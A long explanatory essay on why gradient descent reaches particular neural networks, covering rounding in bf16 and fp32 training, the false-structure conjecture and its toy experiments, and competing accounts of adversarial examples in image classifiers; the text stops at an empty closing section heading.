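# Why gradient descent arrives at some neural networks and not others, and how approximation shapes the result

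## What training computes and what it leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. The network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this layer after layer to produce an output, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The weights usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a collection of examples, the training data. In a large network, very many settings of the weights match the same examples but can produce different outputs for other inputs. Which of these settings a training run reaches depends on the data, the architecture (how the layers connect), the training algorithm, and the approximations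 the computer makes while running it.

Training works by lowering a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training data. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss is often the sum of the squared errors. The standard way to lower it is gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small move against the gradient brings the loss down. One step replaces the weights w by

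w − η · ∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss L at w, and η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number. A run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Popular variants such as Adam rescale the gradient first but keep the same skeleton.

### Why the loss does not name one network

A minimiser is a setting of the weights that makes the loss as small as possible. There is usually more than one, so the instruction to minimise the loss doesn't specify which of them to choose.

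A toy network with two weights, a and b, computes ax + b and is trained on one example, with input x = 1 and target output 1. Every pair with a + b = 1 fits this example perfectly. These pairs form a line, and together they give every possible output at x = 2. The squared error has the same slope in a as in b, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. From a = b = 0 it arrives at a = b = 0.5, which gives 1.5 at x = 2. From a = 2, b = 0 it arrives at a = 1.5, b = −0.5, which gives 2.5. The loss is zero in both cases, so the starting point and the algorithm determine which solution training reaches. Researchers use the term implicit bias for a training algorithm's tendency to reach some of the networks that fit the data rather than others, even though the loss is the same for all of them.

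The dimension count from the toy example carries over to real networks. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a network with n weights and d training examples, where n is larger than d. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension, so the minimisers should form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. Cooper proved this for networks built from smooth functions, provided that a perfect fit exists, though the data may have to be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Each additional example normally removes another dimension, so nearly all the networks that fit the first d examples will miss the next one, at least slightly, unless something other than the loss has selected among them.

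Part of this abundance is harmless. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, changes the order of the network's parameters but not the function it computes. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a network of n neurons that learns to imitate a target network. There are exactly n! isolated minimisers if the two networks are the same size, and infinitely many minimisers if the learner is larger. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) finds that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join such reordered copies into a single connected set. When the data cover the whole input space, every network with zero loss computes the same function, so the choice among them hardly matters, but it does matter with real training data, which are finite.

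### Four approximations

Theorists mostly study an idealised network, which is either an exact minimiser of the loss or the limit of training in exact arithmetic with infinitely small steps. A real training run produces the computed network, which is stored in a machine's memory. Four approximations make the computed network differ from the idealised one.

In practice, training estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data, because summing over all the examples would take too much computation. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and its estimates are correct on average, though nearly every one has some error. Training also takes steps of finite size, whereas gradient flow, an idealization with infinitely small steps, follows a smooth curve downhill. Finite steps can prevent training from settling at a minimiser where the loss curves too sharply.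 Training also stops after a finite time, and the computer rounds every number it produces.

Rounding has had the least attention. Most analyses of gradient descent assume exact arithmetic, as Shin and Park note in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026), and their results show that this simplification is not always safe. They studied the gap between a trained model's loss on its training data and its loss on fresh data. For convex, smooth losses, the standard bound on that gap after T steps on n examples is proportional to T/n. When weights are confined to an evenly spaced grid and every update is rounded to the nearest grid point, the worst case becomes T/√n. In that case, the average gradient sits at a rounding threshold, and one extra example pushes it over, making every later step one grid point longer. After T steps, the runs with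 and without that example are T grid points apart, however large n is. This is a worst case with a very simple loss, but no comparable effect occurs in exact arithmetic.

### How a computer rounds

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two, with a sign, a fixed number of significant bits, and a power of two that sets the scale. Higham (2018), in *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*, gives the number of significant bits in the formats that matter most in machine learning: 8 for bf16, 11 for fp16 and 24 for fp32. Scientific computing mostly uses fp64, which has 53.

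Because the number of significant bits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. In bf16, neighbours are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 1/32 apart between 4 and 8. When the result of a calculation falls between two neighbours, the usual rule, round-to-nearest, is to use the closer one, or the one whose last bit is 0 if they are equally close.

Adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. With three decimal digits, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds back to 1230. This is called absorption, and it happens whenever the small number is less than half the gap between representable numbers around the large one. Higham illustrates it with the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. On a computer the sum stops growing, because the terms shrink while the sum and the gap around it get larger. A reader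 of Higham's post found that the bf16 sum has reached 5.0625 by the 65th term. In fp32 it reaches about 15.40 after 2,097,152 terms.

Absorption also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a short example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals. Training consists largely of long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into pieces. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on four GPUs instead of two, with all else identical, and the loss took a different path. A repeat of the two-GPU run matched the first bit for bit.

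A training recipe therefore does not determine the network down to the last bit. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe how they fixed every bit for a language model of 1.6 billion weights, so that outsiders can replay any training step on different hardware and get identical results. They had to impose one order of addition on every machine, stop compilers from merging a multiplication with the addition after it (which rounds once instead of twice), set extremely small numbers to zero everywhere, and compute each random number from its position in a fixed sequence. Rhyner and colleagues report that this approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary bf16 training.

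Rounding errors enter a step of gradient descent in three places: computing the gradient, multiplying it by the step size, and subtracting the result from the weight. *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (Xia, Massei and colleagues, 2022) analyses each separately. The error in the gradient can be large. *Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks* (Netay, 2025) tracked how many digits of the loss were reliable while a small network learned to read handwritten digits, and in two of eleven consecutive batches none were. Netay calls the gradients from such batches meaningless, which seems too strong, since the network correctly classified 56 and 51 of the 60 images in each and stayed near 90% accuracy.

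Absorption does harm when the update is subtracted from the weight. If the update is less than half the gap between the weight and the next representable number, the weight does not change. If this happens to every weight in the same step, and the gradient is always computed from the same data, no weight will ever change again. Xia and colleagues show this by running gradient descent on (x − 1024)² in an 8-bit format. The run stalls after eight steps without reaching the minimum at 1024, even though the format can represent 1024 exactly.

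### One weight, followed to the end

The smallest useful example has one weight and one training example. Let w be the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the score of the only other class. The network then gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and the usual loss is

L(w) = log(1 + exp(−w)).

Gradient descent starts at w = 0 with step size 1. The slope of the loss is −1/(1 + exp(w)), so each step adds 1/(1 + exp(w)) to the weight.

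In exact arithmetic, the weight w keeps growing forever, because the loss is positive at every finite w and approaches zero only as w grows, so it has no minimiser. Under gradient flow, the weight follows dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w)). Starting from w = 0 at time 0, the solution satisfies w + exp(w) = t + 1. For large t the exponential dominates, so w is roughly log t. Gradient descent with steps of size 1 gives the same growth, with w reaching about 13.8 after a million steps and about 20.7 after a billion.

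Suppose the gradient is still computed exactly, but the weight is stored in bf16. The first step gives 0.5, which bf16 can represent exactly. The second gives 0.87754, which rounds to 0.87890625. The run stays close to the exact one for a while and reaches 4.125 at step 63, where the update is 0.01591. Neighbouring bf16 values are 0.03125 apart here. The update is slightly more than half that gap (0.015625), so the weight rounds up to 4.15625. The next update, 0.01542, is less than half the gap, so the weight rounds back to 4.15625 at step 65 and every step after.

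In fp32 the weight also stops, but much later. Between 8 and 16 the fp32 numbers lie 2⁻²⁰ apart, so the weight stops once the update, 1/(1 + exp(w)), falls below half that gap, 2⁻²¹, at w ≈ 14.556. The run takes about 1.84 million steps to get there, while exact arithmetic would take about 2.1 million. Rounding speeds up the last part of the run because it turns every update between half a gap and one and a half gaps into exactly one gap, and rounding up adds more in total than rounding down removes.

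| Format | Significant bits | Where the weight stops | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 4.15625 | 64 |
| fp16 | 11 | about 6.24 | about 450 |
| fp32 | 24 | about 14.556 | about 1.84 million |
| fp64 | 53 | about 33.27 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

At a million steps a second, the fp64 run would take nearly eight years, so in practice somebody stops it first, and finite time decides the outcome instead of rounding. In bf16 rounding decides it within a blink. The bf16 network ends with a loss of 0.0155 and gives the correct class a probability of 98.5%, and no amount of further training will improve on that. (The example leaves out rounding inside the loss calculation itself, which can turn a small gradient into exactly zero.)

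Smaller steps make this worse. With a step size of 0.1, the exact run only climbs more slowly, but the bf16 run stops at 2.46875. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for the case where some setting w* of the weights fits every example perfectly. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the step size is η, and the format's relative rounding error is ε, then rounding cancels the whole step once the distance to w* is below ε/(ηL + ε) times the smallest weight in w*. This threshold grows as η shrinks, so shortening the steps to follow gradient flow more closely also lets rounding cancel them farther from w*.

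One fix is to round up or down at random, with odds that depend on how near each neighbouring value is. At 4.15625 the update is 49% of a gap, so the weight would still move up on 49% of steps, and Xia and colleagues proved that this kind of rounding helps to prevent the stall. The more common fix is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, add the updates there, and use bf16 only for a working copy. Small updates then reach the bf16 copy late instead of being lost. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, trained a language model this way with a step size of 10⁻⁶. After the first step, 99.42% of its bf16 weights were unchanged, but the small updates kept adding up in the fp32 copy.

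Many people train without the master copy, often without knowing it. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, read the code of 12 public projects for training robot-control models and found that 9 had a default or documented recipe that omits the copy. In Singh's own runs without it, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights were erased at every check. For one model, SmolVLA, at its default step size, the final training loss was about 0.3 without the copy and 0.26 with it, while the success rate on simulated tasks was 59.3% without it and 69.5% with it. The gap in success rate shrank to 4.2 points when the robot re-planned more often, so its size depends on the test. In both cases, the loss curve gave little indication of the gap.

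### Three kinds of claim

Statements about what networks learn come in three kinds that are easy to confuse, and the one-weight example shows how they differ. "Some weight gives a loss below 0.001" is true because w = 7 does. "Gradient descent with step size 1, started at zero, reaches such a weight" is true in exact arithmetic and fp32, where it takes about a thousand steps, but false in fp16 and bf16. "This stored weight has a loss of 0.0155" is true of the bf16 run, and anyone can check it by reading the weight and evaluating the loss.

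Claims that a network exists are often the easiest to prove, because the prover may choose the weights. Cooper shows that a network with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as training examples can fit all the examples exactly. The proof lines the examples up along a direction that separates them, places one neuron's threshold just before each example, and then solves for the output weights one at a time. The proof involves no training, and its weights are real numbers, which a machine may be unable to store exactly.

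Showing that an algorithm reaches a particular network requires a proof about the algorithm's path. For a convex loss with a minimiser, a standard theorem guarantees that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step brings the loss as close to its minimum as one likes. Xia and colleagues show that, with rounding, gradient descent may get only within some neighbourhood of the minimiser, and that coarser number formats make this neighbourhood larger. Most losses in deep learning are not convex, so the theorem does not cover them even in exact arithmetic.

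Anyone with the file of stored weights can test a claim about them without a theory of training. Such a claim is little help in predicting what a second run of the same recipe would produce. It also has to include the arithmetic that turns the weights into outputs. For example, when Rhyner and colleagues moved their language model from two GPUs to four, some of its next-word predictions changed before training had altered any weights.

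## The false-structure conjecture and its two toy experiments

An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, yet make an image classifier put it in the wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A network that does well on ordinary photographs but fails on these must be using a different rule from the one people use. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, proposed a conjecture about what sort of rule deep-learning classifiers learn in general, and supported it with two very small experiments. They also argued that mathematics alone could never prove the conjecture, because computers train networks with approximate arithmetic.

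### A blue line on every fire truck

Their argument starts with a human learner. She sits in a room in a country whose language she doesn't know, looking at pictures, and hears a foreign word whenever a picture shows a fire truck. Every fire-truck picture also happens to contain a small horizontal blue line, and no other picture does. She may conclude that the word means "fire truck", but what she has seen fits equally well with "horizontal blue line", "blue line" at any angle, or simply "line".

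If the test pictures have the same blue line, someone who learned "horizontal blue line" gets all of them right, but a small edit that erases, tilts or recolours the line brings her score on the fire trucks to zero. Someone who learned "line" still recognises the trucks if the line is tilted or recoloured, but not if it is erased. Someone who learned "fire truck" is unaffected by all three edits.

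The formal definition runs as follows. Let M be the set of all inputs of interest, f the rule that gives each input its correct label, and T the training inputs, which are only part of M. A false structure relative to T is another rule g that agrees with f on every input in T and disagrees with it on at least one input outside T. (Every class must also end up with different members under g than under f. With two classes this follows automatically, since an input that leaves one class joins the other.)

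This is much weaker than the fire-truck story suggests. If you take the correct rule for a two-class problem and flip the label of a single picture outside the training set, you get a false structure. So any network that fits its training data but makes one mistake elsewhere has learned a false structure. The definition also doesn't require g to be unstable or simple. Thesing and colleagues point out that a probability measure on M would show how serious the disagreement is, but they leave that for later work.

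The conjecture holds that current training "forces the neural network to learn a different (false) structure", and it attributes three properties to that structure. The structure correlates well with the correct one, which explains why networks succeed. It is unstable, which explains why adversarial examples work. It is also simpler, so a network needs less data to learn it, and the training algorithm converges more easily to the network that captures it. The convergence claim is about implicit bias and is the hardest of these to establish.

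### Experiment I: seven stripes and a tell-tale

The first experiment reduces the fire truck to two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The correct label depends only on x₁:

f(x) = ⌈a/x₁⌉ mod 2

The function divides a by x₁, rounds up to a whole number, and returns 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. Thesing and colleagues set a = 20 and let x₁ run from a/(K + 1) to 1 with K = 26, so from about 0.741 to 1. This range splits into seven stripes with the labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, each between 0.028 and 0.048 wide. The training points are all at least 0.01 away from the edges of the stripes, so changing x₁ by less than 0.01 never changes a training point's correct label.

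The second number, x₂, stands in for the blue line. In some training sets, x₂ is 0.0001 when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0, so a network can get every training label right just by checking whether x₂ is zero. In the other sets, x₂ is always 0, so it carries no information about the label.

All the networks had one hidden layer of 104 neurons with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Thesing and colleagues trained them with Adam for 30,000 passes through the data. They tested each network across the whole range of x₁, once with the tell-tale in place and once with x₂ = 0. A network that has learned the stripes is correct on both tests, while one that relies on the tell-tale is correct on the first but outputs 0 everywhere on the second.

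| Training points | Tell-tale present? | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7, one in each stripe | yes | the tell-tale |
| 5,000 | no | neither rule |
| 5,000 | yes | the tell-tale |
| 10,000 | the paper is inconsistent | the stripes |

Thesing and colleagues write in their description of the setup that the 10,000 points in the last row had no tell-tale, but they write in the conclusion, a figure caption and the appendix that the points had one. This inconsistency matters because they also conclude that no number of points will teach a network the stripes when the tell-tale is present. If the 10,000 points did have the tell-tale, their own network is a counterexample to that conclusion.

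If the setup is correct, the networks could learn either the tell-tale or the stripes in only two runs, and they learned the tell-tale in both. In the other two runs, where there was no easier rule to find, 5,000 points (about 700 per stripe) were too few to learn the stripes, and 10,000 were enough. Either the extra data or the extra training may have made the difference, because both runs made 30,000 passes in batches of 50, so the network with 10,000 points took 6 million steps and the one with 5,000 took 3 million.

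### Why the loss cannot choose between the rules

A solution existed for the network that learned neither rule. Thesing and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.3 that a network of exactly this shape can label all the stripes correctly, ignore x₂ completely, and have arbitrarily low loss.

The proof builds the network by hand. One ReLU neuron produces a ramp that starts at a chosen point and climbs forever. Subtracting a second neuron that starts slightly later makes the ramp level off, and two more neurons bring it back down to zero. Four neurons therefore make a flat-topped bump, and covering each of the four stripes labelled 1 with a bump takes 16 of the 104 neurons. Every weight on x₂ is zero. If Φ is the sum of the bumps, it equals 1 on the stripes labelled 1 and 0 on the others. The finished network outputs 2NΦ − N, which is either N or −N, and each training point adds log(1 + exp(−N))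 to the loss. Raising N brings the total as close to zero as desired. (The printed formula places each ramp 0.01 too far inside its stripe, which would mislabel the narrowest one. Centring the ramps on the edges repairs the proof.)

A network that uses the tell-tale can do equally well. One neuron passes x₂ along, and a large output weight and a constant turn 0 and 0.0001 into −N and N. Both kinds of network can push the loss towards zero, so they can't be told apart by their loss, even though one is stable and the other fails if x₂ changes by 0.0001. If training reliably produces the network that uses the tell-tale, the cause must be how the algorithm gets there.

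Which rule is simpler in this construction also depends on the measure. The tell-tale rule needs only 1 neuron where the stripes need 16, but it requires a much steeper slope. Its score must go from −15 to 15 while x₂ changes by only 0.0001, which takes a slope of 300,000. The stripe network can make the same change across the gap of 0.02 between the safe parts of neighbouring stripes, so a slope of 1,500 is enough. An algorithm strongly biased towards small weights would tend to learn the stripes.

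Adam may be part of the reason the runs went the other way. The gradient for a weight attached to an input is proportional to that input, so the weights on x₂ receive gradients nearly ten thousand times smaller than the weights on x₁. Plain gradient descent would hardly move them at first, and might leave the tell-tale unused for the whole run. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels most of that factor and lets both sets of weights change at similar speeds. Thesing and colleagues used Adam in every run, so their results can't distinguish a bias of deep learning in general from one specific to Adam.

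### Experiment II: sixty striped pictures

The second experiment uses grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a light stripe three pixels wide on a dark background. The label says whether the stripe is horizontal or vertical. Here the tell-tale is a tiny shift in brightness. On a scale where dark is 0 and light is 1 before the shift, every pixel is made 0.01 brighter in vertical-stripe pictures and 0.01 darker in horizontal-stripe ones. Nobody can see the shift, but over 1,024 pixels it adds up to 10.24. The pixels of a vertical-stripe picture sum to 106.24 and those of a horizontal-stripe one to 85.76, so comparing the sum with 96 gives the right label without using the stripe's direction.

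A stripe can take 30 positions in each direction, which makes 60 training pictures. Thesing and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole picture, on these 60. They tested it on 1,000 pictures with the same brightness code and 1,000 with the code reversed, so that vertical pictures were slightly darker and horizontal ones slightly brighter. With shifts between 0.009 and 0.010, the network got 100% of the first set right and 0% of the second.

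A perfect score on the first test set means little, because the training set already contains every possible stripe and each picture in the test set is a training picture with its pixels moved by at most 0.001. The 0% on the reversed set is more informative. A network that was guessing would get about half the answers right, but this one classified every picture by its brightness instead of its visible stripe.

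It had still not learned exactly the pixel-sum rule, as the scores for smaller shifts show:

| Size of the brightness shift | Correct, same code | Correct, reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 to 0.010 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.008 to 0.009 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.007 to 0.008 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.006 to 0.007 | 98.5% | 0.6% |

The pixel-sum rule would score 100% and 0% in every row. Thesing and colleagues think the real rule is probably close to it, but they don't investigate further. The discrepancy is small but awkward for a programme that aims to characterise learned structures. They couldn't state what the network had learned, even though they had planted the false rule themselves in a problem with only 60 training pictures.

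The training was also very short, at just ten steps, because all 60 pictures fitted in one batch and the run made ten passes. The experiment shows which rule this network picked up first, but not whether the network would have kept it through thousands more steps.

### Seeds, optimisers and precision

Thesing and colleagues say in their appendix that they ran the second experiment a few times to get a network with exactly 0%, because some runs produced a slightly different rule. They also say that the paper's scope doesn't include how often, or under what circumstances, a network learns a false structure. This is a large gap, because they conjecture that training *forces* the outcome. They report neither of the obvious tests, which would be to repeat Experiment I from a few hundred random starting points and count how often the network learns the false structure, and to do the same with plain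 gradient descent.

They don't vary the number format either, which is odd because their case against a mathematical proof rests on inexact computation. The tell-tale in Experiment I is small enough for rounding to matter. With the default settings of TensorFlow, the software they used, the first-layer weights start at random values no larger than about 0.24, so x₂ initially adds at most 0.000024 to a neuron's sum. The input x₁ typically contributes around 0.1, and bf16 numbers near that value are about 0.0005 apart. If the network stored its sums in bf16, absorption would erase the tell-tale in nearly every neuron, while fp32 would easily preserve it. The gradient would still push up the weights on x₂, since it depends on x₂ itself and not on the rounded sum. Coarse rounding might therefore only delay learning of the false rule, but this would need to be tested.

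### Is it really a postulate?

Thesing and colleagues write that the conjecture "can never be proven with standard mathematical tools". They argue that every real network results from inaccurate computations and that training rarely if ever finds an actual minimiser. They compare the conjecture to a postulate in physics, such as the constancy of the speed of light, which theory and experiment can support but not prove.

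The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Floating-point arithmetic only approximates arithmetic on real numbers, but its results are exactly defined. Once the data, the random seed, the rounding rule and the order of every operation are fixed, a training program is a function from one finite string of bits to another. We can prove that the weight stops at 4.15625 in bf16, and Donaghy and colleagues fixed every bit of a far larger run.

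The same approach would work on Experiment I. A laptop could check whether the network with 7 training points outputs 0 for every x₁ between 20/27 and 1 when x₂ = 0, since that interval contains only about 4.35 million fp32 numbers. The result would be a theorem about the computed network. It would be uninteresting and would not cover networks trained from other seeds, but its proof would require no law of physics.

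General theorems about inexact training are also possible, such as those on rounding by Xia and colleagues and by Shin and Park. Hansen later worked on a related problem. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove limits on what algorithms can compute when they can read their training data to any finite accuracy but never exactly.

The phrase "the current training process" makes the conjecture hard to prove, because it covers whatever architectures, data sets and optimisers people are using, and these change. The "actual structure" of a cat is no better defined, since the formal rule f assumes that somebody has already settled the correct label of every possible image. Exact arithmetic would not fix either problem. Parts of the conjecture become provable when researchers define the terms precisely. Theorists have since shown that, for certain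 clustered data, gradient descent reaches a fragile network although stable ones exist.

The comparison with the speed of light also gives the conjecture too much credit. Physicists derive exact quantities from that postulate, such as how much a moving clock slows down, and one solid exception would refute it. The conjecture predicts no quantity and doesn't specify which false structure a network will learn. Taken literally, it already has an exception, because the network with 10,000 points learned the stripes. That network probably had no tell-tale to learn, which is a fair defense, but it makes the conjecture a conditional claim that training tends to find an easier rule if the data contain one that fits. This is a plausible, ordinary empirical hypothesis, which researchers can test by counting how many training runs find such a rule.

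### Adversarial examples as evidence

Most of the evidence that Thesing and colleagues cite comes from real image classifiers. Networks confidently assign everyday labels to images that people can't recognise as anything. Changing one pixel can change a label. Adding a single, almost invisible pattern to every picture in a test set can change more than 90% of the labels. They argue that none of this would happen if networks recognised objects the way people do.

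That is hard to dispute. But adversarial examples mostly show what a network's rule isn't, and they can't establish that the rule is simpler than the human one or that training reaches it more easily.

A month earlier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) had proposed what became the main rival account. It treats a feature as any function h that turns an image into a number. With labels y equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·h(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point towards the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst allowed small change to each image. Many features might be useful without being robust, and training only for accuracy does not penalise a network for using them.

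In their best-known experiment, they altered every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat". To a person, most of the new labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on these pictures and labels correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When they assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of each picture pointed consistently to a wrong class, the new network still classified 43.7% correctly.

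The invisible changes therefore carry real information about the classes, and that information also holds for unaltered pictures. The blue line is misleading here as a model of real photographs, because it is an accident of the training set and useless on a real street, while the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are genuine regularities in the images. On their account, the network performs its task using signals people can't see, and its rule is "false" only in the sense that it isn't ours. Thesing and colleagues partly concede this when they list, among the positive consequences of their conjecture, that a learned structure might contain useful information that people miss.

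Ilyas and colleagues also argued that vulnerability is partly a property of the data. They rebuilt the training images to contain, as far as possible, only the features that a robust network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that the protection is limited. When an attacker could change each colour value by at most 3 of its 255 levels, a network trained on the rebuilt images was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8 levels, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while a network trained directly on adversarial examples was still 61.6% accurate.

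The two accounts overlap more than you would expect from their titles. Bastounis and colleagues attribute instability to a feature that correlates well with the correct labels but is itself unstable, and they cite Ilyas and colleagues for the empirical side. The accounts differ mainly over simplicity. Ilyas and colleagues' account requires only that fragile features be predictive, whereas Thesing and colleagues' also requires them to be easier to learn, and the relabelling experiment gives no evidence about whether they are.

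Neither account covers every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and Crawford and colleagues set out to measure how common these are. They attacked one network and then gave the altered pictures to four others that differed from it only in their random seeds. If the four also changed their answers, the attack had probably altered a feature that all the networks used. If their answers hardly changed, the attack had exploited a flaw specific to the first network's weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. With changes of at most 1 level in 255, 64.3% of the successful attacks were bugs by the loosest of their three thresholds. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8.

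For the smallest perturbations, much of the failure is specific to the computed network that one seed produced, so it is poor evidence about what training teaches in general. Failures under larger perturbations are better evidence, because networks from different seeds share them. The training algorithm also affects the share of bugs. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. At 1 level, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the shared features remained as fragile as before.

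### Stability without the human rule

Ordinary classifiers are about as vulnerable to attack as they were in 2019. Crawford and colleagues' standard network was only 0.7% accurate against changes of 8 levels. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify attacked pictures generated during training, helps a great deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 such networks from a public leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of untouched pictures correctly, and 75.28% under attack at 8 levels. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 30 robust networks average 73.12% on untouched pictures and 46.69% under attack at 4 levels. On untouched pictures, robust networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Thesing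 and colleagues' phrase "universally unstable" still fairly describes ordinarily trained networks, but it is too strong for the best adversarially trained ones, at least against attacks of the size they trained on.

Thesing and colleagues held that the instability would remain until someone could guarantee that a network had learned no false structure. If so, much more stable networks should be much closer to the human rule. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust networks to favour opposite classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the same two classes. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The four networks matched people's choices between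 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

Those four scores look worse than they are, because their average had to be 50%. The two networks used to make each picture always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. One network could still have scored well above the others by sharing the human rule, but none did. The more informative comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

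A network can therefore be fairly stable and still have learned a rule other than the intended one. The definition of a false structure allows for this, since it requires only a disagreement somewhere outside the training set. The conjecture added the link between false structures and instability. Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that those with higher accuracy under attack agreed more closely with people.

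## Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

According to the universal approximation theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired throughout that region, as long as the nonlinear function in their neurons is not a polynomial. The theorem does not limit the number of neurons required, and it gives no procedure for finding the weights from training data.

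For some problems, knowing that a solution exists is enough to find one. If an equation has a solution in whole numbers, a program that tries every combination of whole numbers will eventually reach it. But a neural network's weights are real numbers, which no program can try one by one. Bastounis and colleagues proved two theorems (2.2 and 3.4 in their paper) about the gap between the networks that exist and the networks that training can produce.

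### More stripes than the network has pieces

Theorem 2.2 is about stability, and the false-structure conjecture of Thesing and colleagues began from an early form of it. The theorem uses the striped problem of Experiment I, but with infinitely many stripes that get narrower as x₁ approaches zero. Each possible data point lies inside its own stripe. The tell-tale x₂ is a tiny number δ for the label 1, and 0 for the label 0. A ReLU network of any size can fit such data by multiplying x₂ by 1/δ, which gives exactly 1 or 0.

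Suppose a network with one hidden layer of 104 neurons, the size used in Experiment I, labels 315 consecutive stripes correctly. If x₂ is then set to zero at every point, all the points lie on a line. Each ReLU neuron switches on or off at most once along this line, so the 104 neurons cut it into at most 105 pieces, and on each piece the output is a straight-line function of x₁. At least one piece contains three consecutive points, whose labels alternate. A straight line crosses the threshold between the two answers at most once, so the network gets at least one of the three wrong. It labelled all three correctly before, and the points labelled 0 have not moved, so the mistake must be at a point labelled 1, where the only change was x₂ going from δ to zero.

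The hand-built network of bumps that can solve Experiment I is also stable on these data, but it uses four neurons per bump, so it needs about 630 neurons for 315 stripes.

The theorem extends this to random data and deeper networks. For any attack size ε, however small, there are data distributions, with δ smaller than ε, that make networks of any fixed dimensions (number of layers and neurons) vulnerable. Given enough random samples, it is very likely that some network of those dimensions fits them all, but that for every network of those dimensions, one change produces wrong answers when applied to at least q of the samples. The change is smaller than ε and affects at most two coordinates. A network of other dimensions is correct at every sample and throughout a small box around it. No training method can avoid these errors while the dimensions stay fixed, and Bastounis and colleagues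 point out that this includes adversarial training.

They conclude that stable and accurate networks exist but that deep-learning methods do not find them. The theorem covers every network of the chosen dimensions, including those that no training run would reach, so it doesn't show a fault in the algorithm or explain which networks gradient descent tends to find. In Experiment I, by contrast, 104 neurons were plenty for a stable network, because there were only seven stripes.

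The theorem also requires a lot of data. The number of samples must be at least C(qN)^(3/2), where N is the maximum number of pieces and the conditions in the proof make C about 4 million. For 104 neurons and a single fragile point, this is more than 4 billion samples. The proof is not designed to keep C small, but deeper networks would need too many samples even if C were 1. Each layer can multiply the number of pieces, so ten hidden layers of 100 neurons allow up to 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, which would require more than 10³⁰ samples.

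Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a network's dimensions must grow with its data, whereas standard practice is to fix them before training. This is a fair point, but people usually choose a larger network when they have more data, and the theorem doesn't rule out choosing one that is large enough.

### Data known only to so many digits

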